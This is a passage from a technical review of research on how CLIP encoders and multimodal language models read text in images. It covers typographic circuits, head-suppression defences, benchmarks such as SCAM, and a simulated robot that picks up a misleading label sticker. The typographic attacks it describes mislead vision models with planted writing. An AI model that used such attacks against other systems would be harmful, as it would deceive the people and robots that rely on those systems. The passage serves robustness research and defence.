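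Hufe and colleagues also compared the class token before and after the attention heads in each layer, and again after the small network that follows them. Both probes usually get better after the attention heads and worse after the small network. The number of principal components needed to capture 95% of the variation in the class token shows a similar pattern, at least in the middle layers of ViT-B. They concluded that attention adds the information to the class token, and looked for the heads responsible.

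### Choosing which heads to remove

If a head carries text to the class token, the class token should attend to the lettering through that head. To measure this, Hufe and colleagues put text at the bottom centre of 10,000 photographs that originally contained very little writing. Let $A_t(x)$ be the attention that the class token pays to patch $t$ of picture $x$ through head $i$ in layer $\ell$. The head's Typographic Attention Score is

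$$T_{i,\ell} = \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \frac{\sum_{t} \mathbb{1}(t)\,A_t(x)}{\sum_{t} A_t(x)}$$

where $\mathbb{1}(t)$ is 1 for patches in the area with the text and 0 for all others. Suppose the class token gives 20% of its attention to itself, 60% to the lettering and 20% to the rest of the picture. The fraction for that picture is then 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75. If the text area is the bottom two rows of a 14 by 14 grid, evenly spread attention would give 0.14.

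Most heads in ViT-B show no preference for the text, but a few, all in the second half of the network, score more than two standard deviations above the average. The accuracy of the probe for the written name starts to rise sharply only after the layers with these heads.

A head can score high without carrying text. It might always attend to the bottom of the picture, or it might attend to the lettering but pass on only its colour. Hufe and colleagues therefore tried removing each head, starting with the highest score, by setting its contribution to the class token to zero. They left a head off only if this improved accuracy on photographs with wrong names. They stopped once a removal would have brought the total loss of accuracy on clean photographs to one percentage point, or when ten heads in a row had failed to help. They call the removed heads a typographic circuit.

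The table shows the effect on zero-shot accuracy, in percent. The last two columns are for IIIT5K, with a short list of candidate words.

| Model | Heads removed | Wrong names: before | After | Clean photographs: before | After | Word recognition: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | 46.9 | 66.8 | 74.4 | 75.0 | 55.5 | 25.0 |
| ViT-L | 29 | 51.9 | 72.2 | 79.8 | 79.5 | 65.8 | 35.5 |
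| ViT-H | 24 | 54.1 | 75.3 | 83.7 | 83.4 | 63.5 | 51.3 |
| ViT-g | 29 | 46.7 | 68.8 | 83.2 | 82.6 | 65.1 | 51.4 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 | 61.9 | 78.6 | 85.1 | 84.7 | 74.8 | 54.5 |

ViT-g gains the most on photographs with wrong names, 22.06 points, and every model loses less than one point on clean photographs. On two other collections, ViT-L loses 1.74 points (types of aircraft) and 1.17 points (dishes of food). The search used lettering added by software, but the improvement carries over to handwriting. ViT-B gains 31 points on Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs of objects with handwritten notes.

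Hufe and colleagues report that the circuits contain at most 10.1% of a model's heads, with the highest share in ViT-L. That share may be too high because they count 288 heads in ViT-L, or 12 in each of its 24 layers, while Gandelsman and colleagues count 64 in the last four layers, or 16 in each. If every layer has 16 heads, the total is 384 and the share is 7.6%.

The removed heads carry most of the information about the misleading text, but not all. Hufe and colleagues also ran a text detector on the pictures and blurred whatever it found, which raised accuracy to 68.5% for ViT-B and 79.6% for ViT-g. If blurring gives the largest gain possible from removing the text's influence, switching off the heads recovers 92% of that gain in ViT-B and 67% in ViT-g. The rest of the information presumably reaches the class token through other heads.

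The word recognition scores also suggest that the circuits are incomplete. They fall by 12 to 31 points, so the heads matter for ordinary reading as well as for typographic attacks. But ViT-bigG still picks the right word more than half the time. The search didn't test word recognition, and it could stop while other heads still carried information about the text.

The same method works on WhyLesionCLIP, a version of CLIP for diagnosing skin lesions. Adding misleading text to one set of melanoma pictures lowered its accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and removing the heads raised it to 81.4%. Probes recover added words more easily from a related model for X-rays. Hufe and colleagues suggest this is because X-rays often have printed markers, such as an "R". That would fit the evidence that encoders learn to read from pictures containing text.

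### Turning the attention up and down

Removing a head also removes anything else it carries, so Hufe and colleagues tried a more selective test. In the heads of the circuit, they set the attention that the class token pays to itself to a chosen value $\alpha$, and rescaled its attention to the patches so that the total remained 1:

$$A^{\alpha} = \left[\alpha,\;\; \frac{1-\alpha}{\sum_t A_t}\,(A_1, \ldots, A_T)\right]$$

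For example, a head might give 0.5 of its attention to the class token, 0.4 to the lettering and 0.1 to the rest of the picture. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.9 changes the last two numbers to 0.08 and 0.02. The lettering still gets four times as much attention as the rest of the picture, but the head passes on only a fifth as much from the patches as before.

Typographic attacks become less effective as $\alpha$ increases and more effective as it decreases. (One figure caption in the paper reverses this.) This two-way effect is better evidence than removal alone that the heads carry information about the text. Removing the heads might weaken an attack just by damaging the network, but it is harder to see why increasing the attention to the patches would strengthen the attack unless information about the text were coming through these heads.

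The attention also varies in this way without any intervention. The highest-scoring head in ViT-B is head 5 in layer 6, about halfway through the network. If we compare a randomly chosen photograph that has an added name with one that doesn't, the head's total attention to the patches is higher for the one with the name about 89% of the time. The photographs without added names fall into two groups, and inspection showed that the group with higher attention also contains writing, such as watermarks and copyright tags. Hufe and colleagues suggest that the head attends mainly to the class token when there is no text to pass on.

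### Finding the heads without labels

The search in *Dyslexify* needs labelled photographs, and its score measures where a head attends without checking what it takes from there. A group at the University of Virginia has published two methods that address both problems. (Its first author, Bohan Liu, is not the Liu of *Data or Language Supervision*.)

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, begin with what a head takes from each token. Let $v_j$ be the vector it takes from token $j$, $A_j$ the class token's attention to that token, and $o = \sum_j A_j v_j$ the head's output. For any direction $u$, the output along it is $F = o \cdot u$. A small increase in the raw attention score $s_j$, before the scores are converted into proportions, changes $F$ at the rate

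$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j} = A_j\,(v_j \cdot u - F)$$

Suppose a head divides its attention evenly between a patch of lettering, where $v_j \cdot u$ is 2, and a patch of background, where it is 0. Then $F$ is 1, and the rates are 0.5 for the lettering and −0.5 for the background. If $v_j \cdot u$ were 1 for both patches, both rates would be 0. The Typographic Attention Score would be the same in both cases because the attention is the same.

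The method uses random directions for $u$, which avoids the cost of learning meaningful ones. For each direction, it averages the positive rates over the patches with text and over the other patches, and calculates the text's share:

$$\text{nTAS} = \frac{\text{average over text patches}}{\text{average over text patches} + \text{average over other patches}}$$

A head's score is the average of this share over all the directions and pictures. By default, a head counts as a text head if it scores more than one standard deviation above its layer's average. Liu and colleagues then set $\alpha$ to 1 in those heads, so they pass on nothing from the patches. The search needs 1,280 pictures with text added at the edges, but no labels for what the pictures show. It takes less than a minute per model.

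Liu and colleagues compare the random directions to lottery tickets, a few of which happen to line up with something the model represents. But the score averages over all the directions, including those that don't. Over many random directions, the average positive rate for a patch is proportional to $A_j \lVert v_j - o \rVert$, which is large when the head attends to the patch and takes something unusual from it. So the score probably finds heads for which lettering stands out, but it doesn't identify what those heads represent about the lettering.

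Their other paper, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), uses learned directions instead. For each head, they train an encoder that represents the head's output with a few active features from a large dictionary. They also train a shared decoder to predict from these features what the whole attention layer adds to the token.

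A second score, the Clarity Score, uses these features and doesn't require adding text to pictures. It is the average cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the pictures that activate a feature most. A feature for Siamese cats will have a high score, because its pictures all look alike. A feature for lettering may respond to bottles, book covers and landscapes with watermarks, so its score will be low. A head counts as a text head if its features have unusually low scores for its layer.

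The table gives average accuracy over five models, from ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG/14. RTA-100 consists of 1,000 typographic attacks. For the edited photographs, an image-editing model added wrong category names to 5,000 ImageNet pictures, in forms such as neon signs or billboards.

| How the heads were chosen | RTA-100 | Edited photographs | Clean photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heads suppressed | 55.1 | 57.7 | 81.5 |
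| *Dyslexify*, rerun by Liu and colleagues | 66.1 | 71.4 | 81.3 |
| nTAS with random directions | 71.7 | 77.0 | 81.0 |
| nTAS with learned features | 70.8 | 76.7 | 81.1 |
| Clarity Score | 69.9 | 75.3 | 80.5 |
| Clarity Score, decided for each picture | 67.7 | 74.8 | 81.4 |

The new methods beat *Dyslexify* on both sets of attacks. Part of the gap may come from rerunning *Dyslexify* with less labelled data, since Hufe and colleagues report an average of 68.5% on RTA-100 with more. The Clarity Score's largest gain is 46.9 points, for ViT-H/14 on the photographs with handwritten notes, but that set has fewer than 200 pictures.

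With the Clarity Score, ViT-bigG/14 loses 3.3 points on clean photographs, which the average doesn't show. The version in the last row reduces this loss to 0.4 points by suppressing a head only when its output is much larger than it usually is for pictures without text. It does need some labelled attacks, which Liu and colleagues use to choose the threshold.

nTAS does not need the learned features. Random directions do at least as well in the table. Liu and colleagues also suppressed the heads one at a time and checked how well each score predicted the resulting gain in accuracy. In ViT-B/16, a version of nTAS that used no dictionary had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the gains, compared with 0.57 for nTAS with learned features. The Clarity Score, which needs the dictionary, had the highest correlation, at 0.71.

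As a control, Liu and colleagues suppressed 20 random sets of late-layer heads in each model, each set the same size as the one chosen by the Clarity Score. The average effect on the edited photographs ranged from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 7.9, depending on the model. The best random set in each model produced a gain of between 11.7 and 16.5 points. The heads chosen by the Clarity Score beat the best random set in every model, but only by 0.2 points in ViT-bigG/14.

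So a gain in robustness is not very strong evidence by itself that the suppressed heads specialise in text. The results on clean photographs add some support, because suppressing random heads lowers performance there by 3.9 to 11.6 points on average, far more than suppressing the chosen heads does.

Both methods suppress heads only in the last fifth of the layers, so they would miss the highest-scoring head in *Dyslexify*'s ViT-B. Yet they do about as well as *Dyslexify* on that model. Text that enters the class token halfway through the network may have little effect on the answer unless late heads add to it. This would fit Gandelsman and colleagues' finding that the last few attention layers contribute most of the embedding.

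It is less clear that every image encoder has a distinct group of text heads. Liu and colleagues also tested the encoders of several multimodal language models, many of which have no class token. In Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL, silencing the chosen heads raised accuracy on attacked pictures by about one to two points. In one Gemma model, silencing random heads from the same layers worked equally well except on the hardest questions. In InternVL3.5, silencing the chosen heads had almost no effect, and the heads selected in the deepest layer differed largely between two independent runs. Liu and colleagues suggest that this encoder may have no localised circuit.

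### Features smaller than a head

A head can carry several kinds of information at once. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, therefore intervened on smaller units. A sparse autoencoder approximates a token's vector $x$ as

$$x \approx b + \sum_j f_j(x)\,n_j$$

where each $n_j$ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and $f_j(x)$ is how active that feature is. Training rewards an accurate approximation and penalises activity, so that most features are inactive for any given token. If some features respond mainly to text, one can suppress them and leave the rest of the vector alone.

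Joseph and colleagues trained autoencoders on every layer of CLIP ViT-B/32. To see what the autoencoders' features do, they turned each one up across all the image patches and measured how CLIP's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. They tested 12,000 features in layer 11 and found that 1,322 had a strong effect. About 100 of those could push nearly all the probability onto a single word. Turning up features could steer CLIP toward about 11% of the vocabulary, compared with 1% for the network's own neurons.

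Suppressing features that respond to text reportedly protects CLIP from typographic attacks better than earlier methods did, and it worked best in the middle layers. The advantage of the middle layers may not be specific to text, since they were also reported to work best for separating hair colour from gender and birds from their backgrounds.

The class token activates few features in the early layers but many from the middle of the network, starting at about layer 6 or 7. This is roughly where *Dyslexify*'s highest-scoring head sits in ViT-B. The change involves all kinds of information, so text alone can't explain it, but it suggests that the class token takes in much of the picture's detail around this stage.

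### What does removing a head prove?

These experiments show that the class token gets much of its information about writing through a few heads. They don't establish that those heads recognise the words or their meaning.

For fixed attention weights, a head applies a linear map to the token vectors and adds up the results. Suppose *torch* covers two patches, and each patch token represents only its own letters, "tor" and "ch". The head can add the vectors for the two pieces, but "ch" contributes the same vector to *torch* as it does to *touch*. To place *torch* near *flashlight* and other words near their synonyms, the encoder generally has to do more than add the pieces' vectors. It could do this in the patch tokens before the head collects them, or in the class token afterwards. Removing the head would stop the attack in either case.

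*Dyslexify*'s ablation changes only what the heads write to the class token, so it provides especially little evidence about the patch tokens. If the encoder recognises words in the patches, much of that ability may survive the ablation.

The learned features are further evidence of what the heads carry. Liu and colleagues describe one feature whose pictures contain similar-looking text, such as "Tamron" and "Tabor", with unrelated meanings. They also added words from a set of 100 to pictures and looked at the ten pictures that activated each text feature most. In layer 11 of ViT-B/16, 69% of the text features had the same word on at least five of their ten pictures. So the heads seem to carry information about which word is present, as well as whether there is any writing.

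However, the nTAS scores that pick out the heads don't depend on the words being readable. When Liu and colleagues replaced the real words with scrambled letter shapes, the heads ranked in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.98 in ViT-B/16 and 0.79 in ViT-H/14. In ViT-B/16, even rankings made with plain or blank borders predicted the effect of suppressing each head about as well as rankings made with real words. Some of the heads in that model may therefore respond to borders in general. In ViT-H/14, rankings made with borders without writing were much worse at predicting these effects.

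Typographic attacks on zero-shot classification can't show whether the heads carry meaning either, because spelling alone is enough to make them work.

Running the synonym and look-alike tests on models with these heads removed could show what the heads carry. If *torch* and *touch* moved apart but *torch* and *flashlight* stayed close, the heads would be carrying mainly spelling, and the meaning would have to reach the class token another way. Running the same tests on the patch tokens would show whether the encoder relates words by meaning before the heads collect them. Wang and Ma found a clear separation by meaning only in the final block, while in at least some models the written name reaches the class token earlier. The class token may therefore receive the spelling before the meaning, but no one has yet tracked both in the same network.

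## What happens in models built on these encoders?

CLIP classifies a picture by comparing one embedding with the embeddings of captions. A multimodal language model usually ignores that embedding and keeps the patch tokens instead. A small network called a connector turns each patch token $z_i$ into a vector $e_i = C(z_i)$ of the length that the language model uses for its own tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the simplest design, the language model then receives the sequence

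$$e_1, e_2, \ldots, e_n,\; t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_m$$

where the $t$ vectors represent the user's question. It generates its answer one token at a time. LLaVA, a family of open multimodal language models, uses OpenAI's ViT-L/14 with pictures of 336 by 336 pixels, which makes 24 × 24, or 576, patch tokens.

Using the patch tokens instead of CLIP's single summary vector could make a large difference for reading text. The summary vector has only 768 numbers to represent a whole page, whereas a language model can attend at each step to the patches that show the next word it has to copy. The patches may therefore preserve spelling that the summary vector loses. They must contain some information about the text, at least up to the layers where attention heads move it to the class token. There seems to be no direct comparison that applies the same spelling probes to the patch tokens and the class token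 of one encoder.

### Heads that copy from the picture

Some of the language model's own attention heads specialise in fetching text from the image. To find them, Baek, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?*, hid a short answer, such as a passkey of several digits, in a long text rendered across 2 to 12 images, then asked the model for the answer. A head gets a hit when the model generates a correct token while the head's strongest attention is on a patch that covers part of the answer. The head's score is the fraction of answer tokens it hits, so two hits on a four-token answer give 0.5. They count a head as text-reading if its score averages more than 0.1 over 1,200 examples and exceeds 0.1 on at least a tenth of them.

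The table compares the effect of masking 20 of these heads with that of masking 20 retrieval heads, which copy words from text that the model receives as characters. The DocVQA questions are about pictures of documents, and the HotpotQA questions are about passages supplied as characters. The scores measure overlap with the right answer.

| Model | Test | No heads masked | Text-reading heads | Retrieval heads | Random heads |
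|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | DocVQA | 76.3 | 59.7 | 67.1 | 75.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | HotpotQA | 49.6 | 47.5 | 37.3 | 48.9 |
| InternVL2-8B | DocVQA | 39.1 | 24.2 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| InternVL2-8B | HotpotQA | 35.8 | 34.8 | 25.7 | 33.5 |

Masking the text-reading heads mainly hurts answers about documents, while masking the retrieval heads mainly hurts answers about typed text. But the effects overlap. In Qwen2-VL, masking the retrieval heads also lowers the DocVQA score by nine points, far more than masking random heads does.

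Baek and colleagues nevertheless call the two groups clearly distinct, because of the heads that belong to at least one group, only 34.7% belong to both in Qwen2-VL-7B and 13.3% in InternVL2-8B. This measure makes the overlap look small, since if the groups were equally large, 34.7% would mean that about half of the heads in each group also belonged to the other.

Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Recognition*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion with two smaller Qwen models. They had the models transcribe whole passages, tables and formulas instead of asking for one hidden answer. In Qwen2-VL-2B, between 13 and 17 of the top 20 text-reading heads are also among the top 20 retrieval heads. With 336 heads in total, we would expect about one by chance. Switching off the top 20 retrieval heads raised the model's transcription error from 0.11 to 0.62 (0 is a perfect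 copy). Switching off the heads for reading running text cut the model's recall of facts hidden in typed text from 91% to 36%.

This is good evidence that, in these Qwen models, reading text from a picture relies heavily on a general copying ability. The lower overlap in InternVL2 may reflect a real difference between model families, since Huangfu and colleagues measured this overlap only in Qwen models. They also compared general models with versions specialised for transcription, and found that 17 to 20 of the top 20 heads stayed the same. Specialising a model seems mostly to change how strongly it relies on heads it already has.

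In another experiment, Huangfu and colleagues made pairs of images that differed in a single character. They kept the heads' attention unchanged for one image, but replaced the information the heads took from the patches covering that character with the corresponding information from the other image. In running text, this multiplied the odds of the other image's character by almost 90, compared with about 2 for random sets of heads. So the patch positions contain the identity of individual characters, and these heads pass it on to the answer. The experiment doesn't show how much of the recognition happened in the image encoder, because the connector and the language model's early layers have also processed the patches by then.

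### A sticky note beside an object

A misleading label might no longer fool a language model that can look at the writing and the object in separate patches. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests this. Nine people used their phones to photograph everyday objects, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock beside a note reading "taxi". The collection has 1,162 photographs, with 660 different object labels and 206 words.

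Each photograph has two edited versions. In one, a patch of the note's own colour covers the word. In the other, software writes the same word back onto the note. The object, lighting and note stay the same, so comparing the three versions isolates the effect of the writing. The model has to choose between the name of the object and the word on the note, so guessing would be right half the time.

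Across 99 CLIP-style models, the handwritten words lowered accuracy by about 26 points on average, and the software lettering by 36. These averages understate the drop for capable models because they include about a dozen weak ones whose accuracy hardly changed, probably because they can't read. The accuracy of the ViT-L/14 encoder that LLaVA uses fell from 99.2% to 33.9%, well below chance.

The choice of training data has a large effect. Several of the models share the ViT-B/16 architecture and trained for the same number of samples on different selections from one web collection. Accuracy under attack was 88.7% with no selection and 71.2% when OpenAI's CLIP chose the training pairs. CLIP tends to prefer pairs whose captions repeat the text in the picture, so this fits Lin and colleagues' finding that such captions teach CLIP to read. Encoders with smaller patches also tend to be more vulnerable,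 perhaps because they resolve the handwriting better.

Westerhoff and colleagues then posed the same choice as a written question to multimodal language models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of these models.

| Model | Word covered | Handwritten word visible |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5 | 58.4 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 98.9 | 58.0 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0 | 84.9 |
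| Gemma 3, 4B | 97.2 | 58.1 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.1 | 52.0 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4 | 81.7 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90B | 98.9 | 71.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 |

The table only partly supports their conclusion that larger language models reduce the vulnerability. In both LLaVA and Gemma, the middle-sized model does no better than the smallest, and only the largest improves. LLaVA's 34B version also uses a language model from a different family, so size isn't the only thing that changed. Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion parameters, does worse than both the 27B Gemma and the 34B LLaVA. The newest models tested date from 2025, and current ones may do better.

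The larger models still read text when they resist the attack. On TextVQA, which asks questions about writing in photographs, the LLaVA version with a 34B language model scores 69.3%, compared with 63.8% for a 7B version. The larger version seems better at separating what the note says from what the question asks about. However, Westerhoff and colleagues cite a study by Kimura and colleagues in which models that read better were more vulnerable. Adding an instruction not to fall for typographic attacks made little difference.

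All versions of LLaVA use the same type of encoder. As a zero-shot classifier, that encoder picks the right object in only a third of the attacked photographs, but LLaVA's 34B model picks it in 85%. Unless LLaVA's own training changed the encoder a great deal, the patches must have contained enough information to identify most of the objects. CLIP's summary vector combines the clock and the word "taxi", and the result matches the caption for "taxi" more closely. The language model receives the two in different patches and can use the question to select the relevant one.

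A more robust encoder did not make LLaVA more robust in a test by Westerhoff and colleagues. They trained LLaVA with an encoder called CLIPA, whose accuracy falls by 25 points because of the handwritten words when it classifies pictures on its own, compared with 65 for OpenAI's encoder. The accuracy of LLaVA with CLIPA fell by 44 points, from 89.7% to 45.5%, while the accuracy of LLaVA with the OpenAI encoder fell by 42, from 97.2% to 54.7%.

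One explanation is that writing has less influence on CLIPA's summary vector but is still present in its patches. The two versions of LLaVA also did about equally well on OCRBench (31.6 and 31.9), which we would expect if both encoders' patches preserved about the same amount of text. This is the closest thing to evidence that spelling can survive in the patches when it has less influence on the summary, but it is weak because it comes from one pair of encoders and one small language model, and the researchers didn't tune the training for the new encoder.

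### A robot that picks up the label

Other systems act on CLIP's similarity score directly. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) studies how a misleading label affects a simulated household robot that has to find an object, pick it up and carry it to a given place. A detector finds the objects in the robot's camera image, and CLIP compares a crop of each one with the name of the object the robot is looking for. The robot marks the object with the highest similarity as its goal on a three-dimensional map if that similarity exceeds 0.28.

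Iranmanesh and Liu placed a sticker with the goal object's name on a surface closer to the robot's starting point than the real object. They used only the 59 of 1,199 test episodes in which the robot, without a sticker, either finished the task or failed only when putting the object down. In 40 of the 59 (68%), the robot picked up the wrong thing. It took the sticker 37 times. The other three times, it took a knife that partly hid the sticker, because the image crop of the knife also included the writing behind it. In seven episodes, the robot went on to deliver the wrong item.

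A brief mistake lasts because the robot stores the label in the map. Once the robot has marked the sticker as its goal, it doesn't check again before grasping. In some episodes it wandered off for several seconds and then came back to the sticker because of the stored label.

The experiment shows how a reading error in the encoder can turn into a physical action when nothing later in the system checks it. The remedies Iranmanesh and Liu propose include confirming a label from several viewpoints and classifying the object again just before grasping it. The 68% isn't an estimate of how often real household robots would fail. The original robot software doesn't use CLIP to name objects, and the researchers added that step to imitate other systems that do. They also put the stickers where the robot would see them first, and the simulator lets the robot pick up anything close enough without modelling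 the grasp.

### The same question as characters and as pixels

A model that resists misleading labels may still reason poorly about text it is supposed to read. *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares how seven multimodal language models answer the same questions when the text is given as characters and when it is given as an image. Five of the seven benchmarks cover general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, and their image versions show the questions in black on a white background. The other two ask about scientific articles and Wikipedia pages, and their image versions use images of the real documents.

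They also tried a two-step version, in which the model transcribes the image and then answers from its transcript in a separate query. If a model fails on the image but succeeds from its transcript, it can read the question but fails to use what it has read when answering directly from the image. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems.

| Model | Characters | Image | Own transcript of the image |
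|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 68.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3 | 95.3 | 94.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1 | 94.9 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6 | 30.7 | 94.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0 | 42.5 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.5 | 24.8 | 20.2 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.8 | 8.1 | 55.1 |

Sun and colleagues write that mathematics tasks lose over 60 points when the text is rendered as an image. Only one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, loses that much when the whole problem is in the image. Three of the strongest models do equally well with text and images. Some of the other scores clearly depend on more than arithmetic or reading. Pixtral-12B solves 3.8% of the original problems but 55.1% from its own transcripts, which should contain the same information, so the format of the prompt must matter a great deal.

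The gap also depends on what the text looks like. Changing only the font moved accuracy by up to 47 points. On questions about scientific articles, almost all the models did better with images of the real pages than with the text as characters, and GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 51.9% to 77.3%. On the Wikipedia questions, its accuracy fell from 97.5% to 71.7%. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models' training data included many real documents but few plain renderings like those researchers use in tests.

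Qwen3-VL-8B solves 94.8% of the problems from its own transcripts, so it must be able to read nearly all of them. Yet when it answers from the image, it gets less than a third right. Asking it to transcribe and solve the problem in the same response lowered its score to 18.0%.

### Short answers and what repairs them

Sun and colleagues sorted 4,195 wrong answers into categories that GPT-5.2 proposed and people reviewed. Calculation errors made up 11.1% of the mistakes on typed text and 16.7% of those on images. The share of format errors rose from 5.9% to 8.0%, while the shares of factual and reasoning errors hardly changed.

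They infer that images don't impair a model's knowledge or logic. The percentages alone can't establish this, because each one gives a type of mistake as a share of all mistakes. If a model makes 100 mistakes on typed text and 200 on images, and 30% of each are factual, the number of factual mistakes doubles from 30 to 60 while their share stays the same.

Answer length is better evidence. Qwen3-VL-8B wrote 618 characters on average when the question was typed and 32 when it was an image. Multi-step arithmetic is much harder without writing down the steps, so a model that goes straight to the answer will make more mistakes even if it has read every number correctly. The paper concludes that the models tend not to reason at length about images, although its title suggests that the problem is reading.

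Sun and colleagues tested a remedy based on this diagnosis. They had Qwen3-VL-8B solve about 7,000 training problems as typed text and kept the solutions that reached the right answer. They then trained the model to produce the same solutions from images of the problems, a method called self-distillation because the model learns from its own output. Accuracy on images of new GSM8K problems rose from 30.71% to 92.72%, while accuracy on typed problems stayed about the same.

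| Part of Qwen3-VL-8B that they trained | Accuracy on images |
|---|---|
| Neither | 30.71 |
| Image encoder only | 85.29 |
| Language model only | 92.72 |
| Both | 92.57 |

The benefit extended to another model and beyond mathematics. After the same training, InternVL3-8B almost closed its own gap on GSM8K, and its accuracy on images of general-knowledge questions doubled from 33.9% to 68.0%.

### Is the encoder or the language model the limit?

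Qwen3-VL-8B's encoder can't have been the main limit on these problems. It stayed frozen while the language model learned to solve 92.72% of them, so its output must already have contained the numbers and words the solutions needed. The transcripts support the same conclusion, and they required no training.

However, training only the encoder brought most of the same improvement, so we can't conclude that the language model alone was at fault. Perhaps small changes to the patch tokens were enough to make the language model treat an image of a problem more like a typed one. The fault seems to lie in how the encoder and language model work together, and changing either one can largely fix it.

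The encoder is more likely to limit performance when letters are small, blurred or unfamiliar, because a language model can't recover details that the patches don't contain. The language model can sometimes guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence, but it usually can't guess a missing digit in a mathematics problem. Sun and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.238) between a model's transcription errors and its accuracy on images, and suggest that a few misread symbols may matter more than the overall error rate.

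Typographic attacks pose a different problem for the language model, which needs information about both the word and the object to determine whether the writing is relevant. LLaVA's 34B version shows that better decisions are possible even with an encoder that does badly on its own.

None of this requires the encoder to know what words mean. If the patches let the language model recover the letters of "torch", it can use what it learned about torches from text. The encoder may also contribute some of the meaning, but a correct answer about a rendered sentence doesn't show that it did.

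## Does this show that vision and language share one representation?

Researchers who say that vision and language share a representation may mean that one encoder places a written word near pictures of the thing it names. They may instead mean that two encoders arrange the same items similarly, so that neighbours in one are neighbours in the other, or that two networks use the same features to compute their answers. A model can pass a test of one of these claims and fail tests of the others.

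Gjølbye and colleagues matched written names such as "tiger" to photographs by passing both through CLIP's image encoder. Their result therefore tests only the claim about a single encoder and isn't evidence about how a language model represents tigers.

Vennam and colleagues compared CLIP with Llama, but they gave both encoders the same sentences, as pixels to CLIP and as text to Llama. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers can always create a one-to-one match between pictures and text by rendering captions as images, but that this loses the structure that makes each of them useful. Because a rendered caption is still language, researchers have to compare photographs with descriptions to find out whether visual and linguistic representations are arranged alike.

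### Counting shared neighbours

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that networks trained on different data and tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave. In their analogy, pictures and captions are like shadows of the same world, and a sufficiently capable network should recover that world from either.

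Their argument starts from things that occur together. Suppose an idealised contrastive learner has to tell observations that occur close together from random pairs. Its best embeddings satisfy

$$f(a)\cdot f(b) = \log\frac{P(a \mid b)}{P(a)} + c$$

The fraction is how many times more likely $a$ is to occur near $b$ than in general, and $c$ is a constant. If every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description, these probabilities are the same for pictures and descriptions. Two such learners, one trained on pictures and the other on descriptions, would then arrive at the same similarities.

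Real captions leave things out. Suppose dogs and leashes each appear in 10% of scenes, and both appear in 5%. A dog is then five times as likely in a scene with a leash as in scenes generally, and the logarithm of that ratio is 1.6. Suppose also that captions always mention dogs but rarely mention their leashes, so that 1% of captions mention both and another 5% mention only a leash. The ratio falls to 1.7 and its logarithm to 0.5. Both learners could be perfect and still differ in how closely they relate dogs and leashes.

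Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the argument strictly holds only when pictures and text carry the same information. They note that a picture can't easily convey, for example, the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech".

To measure agreement, they take $n$ pictures with captions and find the $k$ nearest neighbours of each picture in a vision model and of its caption in a language model. The score is the average overlap:

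$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\left|N_k^{\text{picture}}(i)\cap N_k^{\text{caption}}(i)\right|}{k}$$

If $k$ is 10 and two of a picture's neighbours belong to the same pairs as two of its caption's neighbours, that pair scores 0.2. On 1,024 pairs from Wikipedia, language models that were better at predicting text also scored higher when compared with vision models. The highest score was 0.16, while guessing would give about 0.01 and perfect agreement would give 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 reflects weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

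CLIP's image encoders scored higher than those trained without captions, but writing in the pictures could explain part of their advantage. For example, if two maps have "Paris" printed on them and both captions mention Paris, an encoder that reads may represent the maps similarly because of the lettering, while the language model represents the captions similarly because of the word. The shared word would then raise the score even if the two models represented the city itself differently. DINOv2 barely distinguishes written words, so its scores should be less affected. Repeating the comparison without the pictures that contain text would show how much the writing affects the scores.

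### Does the agreement survive closer tests?

Koepke and colleagues repeated the test on much larger collections. The score for ten neighbours between DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. In a small collection, two models may return the same car as a neighbour because there is no other car to return. With millions of pairs, the vision model's nearest neighbour can be another car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car.

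A larger collection makes the test harder for any two models, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. The drop therefore reflects a real difference between vision and language. They still have something in common, since 0.008 is about 12,000 times what guessing would give. (The paper gives a figure of about 800 times, apparently using the chance rate for one million pairs.) When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of the collection, so that the neighbourhood grew with it, agreement stayed stable. The models seem to agree about broad categories but disagree about which members of a category are most alike.

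A test on ImageNet supports this reading. Koepke and colleagues ranked all pairs of items by distance in each model and correlated the rankings. The correlation between vision and language was 0.75 when they kept only the three largest patterns of variation in each model, and 0.55 when they kept all the patterns. Longer captions raised the correlation, but made little further difference beyond 100 to 250 words.

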